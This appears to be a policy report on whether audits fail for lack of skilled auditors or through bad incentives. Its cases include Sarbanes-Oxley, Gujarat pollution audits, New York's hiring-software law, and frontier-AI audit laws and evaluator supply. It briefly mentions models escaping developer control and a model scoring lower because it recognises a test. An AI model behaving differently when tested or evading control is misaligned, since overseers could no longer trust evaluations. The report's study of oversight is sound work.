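The American sociologist Lauren Edelman reached a similar conclusion from civil rights law. Employers responded to vague bans on discrimination by creating visible structures such as written policies and complaint offices. Edelman argues that courts came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. Such symbolic compliance requires only a vague law and a judge or regulator who will accept the symbol, so it can occur even when experts are plentiful.

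An audit can become an empty checklist for at least two reasons, which call for different remedies. Training more auditors would help if the cause is a shortage of skilled people, but it would do little if the cause is that everyone involved prefers a checklist.

### The first year of Sarbanes-Oxley section 404

The best-documented case of scarce skills comes from the United States, where Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a listed company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year, and its outside auditor to report on them. American law had required such controls since 1977, but many companies first documented theirs in 2004, as the new requirement took effect.

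The Act also created an audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which wrote the rules for the new audits and inspected some of the first ones. PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) blamed the first year's difficulties on short deadlines, a shortage of staff trained and experienced in testing controls, and the resulting strain on resources. Companies finished their own assessments late, which left the auditors even less time. Many auditors had to plan their work before the company had stable controls to audit.

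In most of the audits the inspectors reviewed, the auditors did much the same testing whatever the level of risk. Some spent too much effort on safe areas, and some risky areas got too little attention. The PCAOB thought the firms' standard tools might have contributed. Decisions such as which accounts and controls to test needed more input from senior auditors, and without such judgement the tools "can turn the audit into an exercise in rules-based compliance".

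Nine firms had also devised a joint framework for rating how serious a weakness was, with terms such as "adjusted exposure" and "upper limit deviation rate". The standard required auditors to judge whether a prudent official would be satisfied. The inspectors suspected that the framework's apparent precision had encouraged auditors to rely on simple numerical thresholds instead, although they accepted that it could produce correct decisions and made teams more consistent.

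A draft of the standard set out three categories governing when auditors could rely on work done by others, such as a company's internal auditors. The final standard dropped the categories, but most firms' methods kept something very like them. The PCAOB thought this probably led auditors to repeat work they could have left to others, which would have used up some of the hours the methods were meant to save.

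Auditors also gathered less evidence in some areas. When a control was faulty, some accepted management's assurance that another control made up for it, without testing that other control. Others traced transactions through a company's systems but didn't ask its staff probing enough questions.

All this fits the idea that scarce judgement leads to standard forms very well, but the review is weaker evidence than it looks. The inspectors examined parts of a limited selection of audits and published no counts. The PCAOB had written the standard, so it had a reason to blame the circumstances rather than the standard. Auditors facing a new regulator may also have documented everything to protect themselves, and might have done so even with twice the staff. These audits were often laborious, so box-ticking isn't always a way of doing less work.

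Later inspections partly support the PCAOB's explanation. The *Journal of Accountancy* (2007) reported that by spring 2007 PCAOB inspectors had found audits more efficient than in the first year, as auditors gained experience and the initial time pressure eased. But the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) had also given auditors guidance on the first year's problems. Efficiency here meant achieving the same aims with less effort, so the improvement doesn't show that auditors were finding more weaknesses.

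In May 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, which, according to the PCAOB, applied to financial years ending on or after November 15, 2007. The regulator evidently didn't expect experience alone to solve the problem.

### The same auditors under different incentives

Companies choose and pay most of the auditors who check them. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client, while a reputation for leniency may attract more clients. If this incentive is why audits become superficial, training auditors better would not fix the problem, and it might make superficial audits more convincing.

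In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Each audit team had four members with degrees in relevant sciences or engineering, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

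Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most were textile plants, where the measurements and visits alone would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely looked at them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 plants under new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

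- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

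Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there.

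Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that to about 5%. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the reductions.

The auditors had not become more skilled. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new rules. A firm with several teams could have sent its best people to the plants where someone might check their work, but every team had to meet the same technical standard. The experiment also didn't depend on attracting new people, since more certified auditors volunteered in both years than the researchers needed.

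The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Higher pay was probably not enough on its own. The average payment rose by 21,000 rupees, but an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them faced about 26,000 rupees in extra costs. Without the repeat readings, most auditors would have made more money by taking the higher payment and continuing to invent readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other, because repeat readings achieve little if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

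Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

The Gujarat case shows that when auditors already know how to do the job, changing who chooses, pays and checks them can make useless audits useful without any training. It doesn't show that skill is unimportant. Measuring smoke is a standard procedure that a second team can repeat with the same equipment. Few people could yet repeat a judgement about whether an AI model is dangerous, and those who could might disagree for good reasons.

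### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has several years of experience with a legal duty to audit AI, under Local Law 144. The city enacted the law in December 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, after delaying the start twice. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tools.

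The required test is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". If a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8. Under an American rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves a closer look.

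Local Law 144 sets no passing score for audits. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Auditors must be impartial and have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker, but they do not have to pass any test of competence.

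A task this routine needs little expert judgement. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas.ai, an auditing firm, has built to automate much of the task. In the Sarbanes-Oxley audits, the firms turned a demanding standard into a routine, whereas in New York the law itself prescribes the routine.

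#### Few employers posted an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. A year later, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a public tracker listed only 25 companies, two of which had since removed their audits. The city had received no complaints.

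These numbers can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can use identical software, yet one may be exempt because its recruiters say they treat the score as one factor among many. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt, which is the problem *Null Compliance* is named for.

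#### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. They found reports from about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

Some of the audits could hardly have detected bias. At least one assigned random scores to imaginary applicants. Another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. The law allows test data when there are too few real applicants. The city had set no requirements for that data, saying it wanted to leave room for good practice to develop.

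Missing data was a wider problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those the auditor could classify. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the unclassified applicants belonged to the group in question. If the unclassified applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%, which is still high for audits that employers and vendors presented as reassuring.

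One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. This is close to what Edelman described, where having an audit is treated as proof of fairness.

Some audits also contained plain mistakes. In some tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above one, which should be impossible if every group is compared with the group with the highest selection rate. Many of these cases arose because auditors read the rules differently. The arithmetic errors, though, suggest carelessness or weak skills, and an authority that licensed auditors might have caught them. The rules allowed most of the other shortcomings.

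#### What the state comptroller found

The city had done little to find such problems. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had examined 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

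DLA Piper reports that the DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it decided whether employers had broken the law. A lack of expertise may therefore not fully explain why the department missed 16 of 17 problems. In this case, officials might have done better by following a checklist.

#### Too few auditors or a weak law

Most of the evidence suggests that audits were missing for reasons other than a lack of auditors, though some employers probably did wait for one. Hiring-software auditors were new in 2023, and Wright and colleagues include waiting for one among seven possible reasons for a missing audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) shows that the city met with the audit industry before enforcement began. Only 26 employers answered Wright and colleagues' enquiries, and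 none blamed a lack of auditors. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them, two sent an audit, and one had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

Several auditors said in interviews for a related study that some employers whose tools were covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to publish the results. They had good reason to, since a poor impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. The results that were published look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule.

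More auditors would not have changed any of this. The law let employers decide whether it applied to them, punished them more for being candid than for staying silent, and relied on complaints from applicants who usually couldn't know that software had rejected them.

A shortage of know-how may still have influenced the wording. A legislature can't easily require a thorough audit if nobody has worked out how to do one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Nearly two-thirds proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. The search ended in late 2024, and methods would have been scarcer still when New York wrote its law. But according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, industry lobbying also shaped the law's narrow definition of the tools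 it covers and the decision to leave out age and disability. Lobbying seems the better explanation for those gaps, since an auditor who can compare selection rates by sex can also compare them by age if the employer has the data.

The city may soon provide a better test. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the DCWP now has more money, more staff and a commissioner who favours aggressive enforcement, though this refers to the department's work in general. If the department starts policing hiring software and employers quickly post audits, weak enforcement was the main obstacle. If employers try to comply but wait months for an auditor, auditors were already scarce and few people had reason to notice.

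### How to tell a skills shortage from a bad incentive

To tell whether audits are careful, a regulator can start by looking at fees. When clients want careful audits and few people can do them, fees rise and clients wait. In Gujarat, fees had fallen below the cost of taking the measurements, which happens when clients want a report and don't care whether it is right. British energy certificates became cheaper in much the same way once there were plenty of assessors. Low fees can also mean auditors have become more efficient, so the regulator needs to estimate what a proper check costs before drawing any conclusion.

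The pattern of errors also helps show whether inexperience caused them. Inexperienced auditors make mistakes in both directions. In the first Sarbanes-Oxley audits, they did too much work in some areas and too little in others, and some reportedly judged weaknesses more harshly than the standard required. In Gujarat, the errors favoured the client, and results clustered just inside the legal limit. Leniency alone doesn't rule out inexperience, because a beginner who doesn't know where to look will also miss problems and give a clean report. But inexperience is a much weaker explanation for results that cluster just inside a limit, or for unfavourable audits that clients pay for and never publish.

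A regulator can also change one condition and compare the results. If the same auditors find more when someone else chooses and pays them, the incentive was the problem. If they find more only after a year of practice or with more time for each client, they lacked skill or time. The accounting studies found that quality fell when experienced people left or became scarce, although companies still paid their own auditors. So a skills shortage can lower audit quality even when incentives don't change. The two problems can also occur together, as they seem to have done for data protection officers.

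A shortage of auditors is easy to miss while a bad incentive persists, because empty audits take little time. Eleven auditors could produce all of New York's published audits when the test was a table of ratios and few employers asked for an audit. In Gujarat, the new rules applied to only about half the eligible plants in two regions, yet some audit firms had no capacity to join in the first year. If the state had demanded real measurements from every plant at once, the audits would have taken far more hours, and the state might have discovered that it had too few auditors.

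## What AI laws ask of auditors and evaluators

New York City's hiring-software law required little of auditors beyond arithmetic. Laws and proposals for frontier AI call for harder work, and they differ on who may do it. Illinois is the first American state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor. California has written rules for AI auditors without making frontier developers hire any. The European Union expects developers of the riskiest models to bring in outside evaluators, but excuses those that look for evaluators and can't find any.

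### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois duty applies to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The yearly audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company reaches the threshold, whichever is later.

Under the Illinois law as enacted, the auditor mainly compares the developer's conduct with its own safety framework. This public document explains how the developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company, but the developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous and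 the safeguards that follow. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the law. The audit doesn't have to cover the sections on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" but specifies only one element of that competence, "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in frontier-model safety. It sets no minimum number of experts, years or past audits, so an accounting firm that had used two machine-learning contractors for a few months could plausibly claim to qualify. No official has to approve the auditor in advance. If the state's Attorney General thought an auditor was unqualified, they could sue the developer for failing to have the required audit, and a judge would have to decide what competence means.

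Audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the term "generally accepted auditing standards" for their rules on auditing financial statements, which cover things such as planning the work, gathering enough evidence and documenting conclusions. These rules would help an auditor check whether a manager approved a risk assessment before a model's release, but they don't help with testing the model for dangerous abilities, for which no generally accepted standard exists.

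Auditors are allowed to see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. But the developer can protect its secrets by restricting copying and note-taking and making auditors read files on its premises. These precautions will add hours to each audit and reduce how many audits a small workforce can complete.

The audit report must name the people who worked on it and describe their methods, their conflicts of interest and the information they reviewed. It doesn't have to state how many hours they spent, though South Korean audit firms already disclose this. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. So in some cases only the developer and its auditor may ever read the whole report, and an outsider would struggle to judge how thorough the audit was.

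Under the Illinois law, a developer that has no audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The law doesn't exempt a developer that can't find a qualified auditor. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue, so a developer that had tried hard to find one might pay little or nothing. Still, it would be safer to hire any available firm and argue that it was competent, and that argument would often succeed because the law defines competence loosely. A shortage is therefore more likely to lower the standard for auditors than to leave audits undone.

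The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the competence and independence rules to shrink the pool of candidates significantly at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It advises developers to start looking for auditors now, and to consider cybersecurity auditors who could learn about frontier models by 2028. This is sensible advice for any one developer, but if several follow it, the slowest will have fewer auditors to choose from.

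In Illinois, the framework duty and the audit duty start on the same day. This could cause the same problem as in the first Sarbanes-Oxley audits, when companies were still documenting their controls as the auditors arrived. Illinois will probably avoid the worst of it, because California has required large frontier developers to publish similar frameworks since January 2026. Skadden suggests that developers hold a trial audit before the audit duty begins, which would give some auditors practice.

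### Compliance audits and risk evaluations

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60% of a set of laboratory questions correctly. A compliance auditor would find the version of the framework in force on the release date and check that the developer ran the test before the release. The auditor would also compare the reported score with the raw results, find out who approved the release, and confirm that engineers had switched on any safeguards the framework required for that score. An experienced security auditor could probably do most of this after some weeks of preparation.

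An evaluator would ask whether 60% is a sensible threshold and whether the questions measure the ability to help an attacker. The model might score higher with better prompts or software tools, or lower if it recognises the test. The safeguards might stop a casual user but not a persistent one. Answering these questions takes a biologist and a machine-learning researcher, and they may still disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts agree little on the key risks.

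A compliance audit would therefore pass a developer that kept every promise but released a dangerous model because it had set the threshold too high. It would also criticise a developer that broke a promise to test a model, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

Auditing companies against their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. If a company commits to testing every model at least 30 days before release, it can easily break that commitment, and an auditor can easily check whether it did. A commitment to test models "appropriately" is hard to break, but an auditor needs far more expertise to judge whether the company has kept it. Vague frameworks would make audits less informative and harder to staff.

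Illinois hasn't completely separated the two kinds of work. The part of the law that auditors must check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, the law, read literally, requires the auditor to look into that claim, which paperwork alone can't prove. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so most auditors will probably ask whether the developer had good grounds for the claim rather than test the model themselves. They will still need someone who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

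The law requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to disclose how much they were involved with each new model, but it doesn't require the developer to use outside evaluators. The developer describes its own policy, as Latham & Watkins point out about similar clauses in California and New York.

Anthropic, one of the developers that the law would cover, has proposed that each developer of advanced AI regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator. Under its June 2026 plan, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluator would then publish a review of that report, including any disagreement about the overall level of risk. This is much closer to judging whether a model is dangerous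 than auditing compliance is. But the duty would start within six months of the law's enactment, a third of the time that Illinois allowed for compliance audits, which are easier.

### California's register and voluntary assessments

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive described them as a framework for independent evaluations and audits. One of the bills, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the controls that a company needs for its AI system to comply with state law, so the requirement seems not to apply to a laboratory that only tests what a model can do.

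To register, an auditor submits contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any certificates it holds, and a description of its services and its standard procedure. Applicants don't take an exam or need a minimum amount of experience, and the agency must state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026) overstates what the register does when it describes California's new laws as setting up a licensing process.

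AB 1405 requires firms to assign people who together have the knowledge and skills for the audit. The agency may investigate a firm after someone reports misconduct, and may remove it from the register. The agency may also adopt further professional standards, so registration could later be better evidence of competence. At first, though, an incompetent auditor could remain on the register until someone complained.

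Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on competence and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them. Those standards also require competence, but the board has no obvious way to judge whether an accountant understood an AI system well enough to audit it.

Before passing the bill, legislators relaxed it in ways that make audits easier to staff but harder to trust. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version starts in 2029 and bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. Under the final version, someone who left an AI company a month earlier may help audit it, provided their old job didn't involve the matter under audit and no other tie, such as owning shares, compromises their independence.

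One clause in AB 1405 could help expose overstretched auditors. Their report must list any serious gaps in their evidence or access, and anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, so an auditor who ran out of time would have to disclose what they left out. However, the report goes to the client, and nobody has to publish it.

The companion law, SB 813, covers more expert auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state will designate for their ability to assess the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain which benchmarks and methods they will use. California will therefore check the competence of would-be IVOs, whereas ordinary registered auditors mostly vouch for their own.

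Hiring an IVO is voluntary, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* states. A company might still want an assessment as evidence in case someone later sues it over harm from its AI. Under SB 813, an audit that met a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

Expertise was also an issue in the debate over SB 813. The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission to write one standard for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport. The final law gave the work to an existing agency, which must consult groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more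 expertise, but it also gives those engineers some influence over who may assess their employers.

By July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement to undergo an AI audit. The Assembly committee lists four bills that included one in earlier versions, among them SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two new laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for later audit requirements, and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. One of that report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so people who help design these checks also move to the companies being checked.

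### Virginia, Massachusetts and the federal government

Virginia is considering going further than a register. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, expects a bill in early 2027. For now, the law doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit or qualify as an auditor.

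The Massachusetts bill that Irwin describes, still pending in November 2026, would demand the most work per developer. Each developer would need one compliance audit and three risk evaluations a year, or four assignments compared with one in Illinois. The risk evaluations would need evaluators, who are harder to find than compliance auditors.

Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, took a different approach in June 2026 with a draft called the Great American AI Act. A federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications and discipline those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to verify compliance and assess whether their safeguards were adequate. A licence would give "qualified" a much clearer meaning than it has in Illinois. But each IVO would need the skills of both an auditor and an evaluator, and strict licensing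 could leave developers with very few organisations to choose from.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers' duties under the bill would vary with their size and include independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk. OpenAI supports the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By September 17, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

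The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. One set of standards could save scarce auditors from repeating the same work for several states. Illinois law already allows a developer to comply with a federal law instead of the state's if Illinois officials find that the federal rules, including those on audits, are at least substantially equivalent.

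Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary process in which the government reviews new frontier models if their developers agree. The government still needs evaluators for these reviews, and a state mandate would need many of the same people.

### The European Union's exemption

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the possibility that a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. If their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks serious enough to affect society as a whole, they agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate the models in addition to running their own tests. To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience evaluating models, and the ability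 to protect confidential information.

A developer may go without an outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

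| Law or code | Who is checked | What is checked | How often | Who is qualified | If nobody is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance, mainly with the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | A firm with "demonstrated competence" | No exemption, and a possible penalty |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration, competence and independence | After a complaint | A registered firm that assigns competent people | No covered audit can lawfully take place from 2029 |
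| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | Risks of an AI system or model | No set interval | An organisation that the state designates | Companies carry on without an assessment |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Systemic risks of the model | For each new model, unless a similar one was safe | An evaluator with expertise in the risk and experience of testing models | The developer may proceed, allowing for more uncertainty |

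The European exemption lets developers be more honest about a shortage than the Illinois law does, because they can admit that they found no suitable evaluator instead of pretending that an unsuitable one was competent. But the developer runs the search and sets the fee and security conditions, so a company that doesn't want an evaluator could make the job unattractive and then report that nobody suitable had applied. Twenty business days is also very little time for an evaluation group to rearrange its work and assemble a team.

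### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Most were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. An amendment moved the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it blamed late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities and assessment bodies. The late standards are the stronger explanation because they affect every company with a high-risk system. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. Without a standard, it has to decide for itself what the law means by, for example, an adequate level of accuracy, and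 the regulator may disagree.

The EU AI Act lets the makers of most listed high-risk systems, including hiring and credit software, assess themselves, so a shortage of assessment bodies affects far fewer companies than it would if every high-risk system needed an outside assessment. The Act requires one mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products that already needed an outside check. Concern about capacity was justified for medical devices, where assessment bodies already had a long backlog.

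The two problems are connected, however. The maker of a biometric system may assess it internally if it applies the official standards in full, but needs an outside body if those standards don't exist. Late standards therefore create more work for outside assessors and leave them without agreed criteria for doing it.

Politics also played a part. Large European companies had publicly called for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the Commission was cutting back digital regulation more generally. The missing standards justified some delay, but not necessarily 16 months. The EU at least chose fixed dates, so standard-writers and assessors know when companies will need them, unlike British energy assessors in 2007.

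### Whether the profession must come first

Like NetChoice, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups objected that no profession existed to carry out AI audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their letter opposing AB 1405, in which they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked comprehensive standards, robust rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. They wanted certified professionals who would keep companies' secrets and face legal consequences for misconduct.

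Much of this was true, and the committee took it seriously, concluding that the main obstacle to requiring independent oversight was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, to what standard, and how to hold auditors accountable. But the groups' letter targeted a bill meant to create rules for auditors. If legislators can't require audits until the profession has rules, and industry opposes the rules because there is no profession, neither the requirement nor the rules will be adopted. In the groups' defence, a register that any firm can join falls well short of the certification they described.

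The British energy certificates support the usual reply that a mandate draws enough people into the work, but they are less reassuring about the quality of that work. Anthropic's plan tries to address both numbers and quality by combining the mandate with published standards for evaluators, a possible licence, and public or pooled money to help new evaluation groups start.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies facing an audit under the Illinois bill, both supported it, which suggests they think they can arrange one. Their support is weaker evidence that there are enough auditors for every company, because they can outbid smaller rivals for the few qualified firms and may prefer a yearly audit of their own promises to something stricter.

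California and Illinois have taken opposite approaches that could complement each other. California's criteria for IVOs are due on January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins. An Illinois developer could choose an auditor that meets those criteria, which would make the Illinois requirement of "demonstrated competence" more specific. The criteria will come too late for anyone to train for the first audits, but firms could use them to prepare for later ones.

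The Illinois mandate may still be too small to support a profession by itself. Only a handful of companies will need an Illinois audit each year, whereas every home seller in England and Wales needed an energy certificate. A firm would hesitate to train a large team for so few clients, especially if a federal law might soon change the rules. Other kinds of AI audit could make the training worthwhile. For example, two California bills before the legislature in July 2026 would require yearly audits of companion chatbots. Those audits would give more people practice in gathering evidence about AI systems, but not in judging whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

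## How many people can evaluate frontier AI and how much work it takes

Few people have tested whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing very demanding but didn't think it was impossible.

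### Counting the evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In late November 2026, its website listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, plus its leaders and policy team.

Those 25 people also do research, so they aren't all free to check companies. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed publicly available models for METR, and eight of its 11 contributors were among the 25.

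*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists twelve member organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. If each had as many technical staff as METR, they would have 300 in total. That estimate is probably too high for the Forum, since one member, the Center for Democracy and Technology, mainly works on policy. But it excludes commercial firms and the British and American government institutes that test models.

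Adding up everyone's staff would also count some of the work twice. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute, which also funds it. A regulator that gets help from METR is relying on the same people as the developers.

Money for evaluation seems to be growing faster than the number of evaluators. In November 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, mentions new researchers from leading PhD programmes and contractors who became full-time employees. The new researchers probably add to the world's supply of evaluators, but the contractors were already doing this work.

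The largest newcomer is the consulting firm Accenture. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, or at least $400 million a year together. If half of that paid for evaluators who cost $500,000 a year each, including overheads, it would fund 400 people, 16 times METR's technical staff. Accenture can't hire that many experienced evaluators without emptying the existing groups, so most of its recruits will have to learn on the job.

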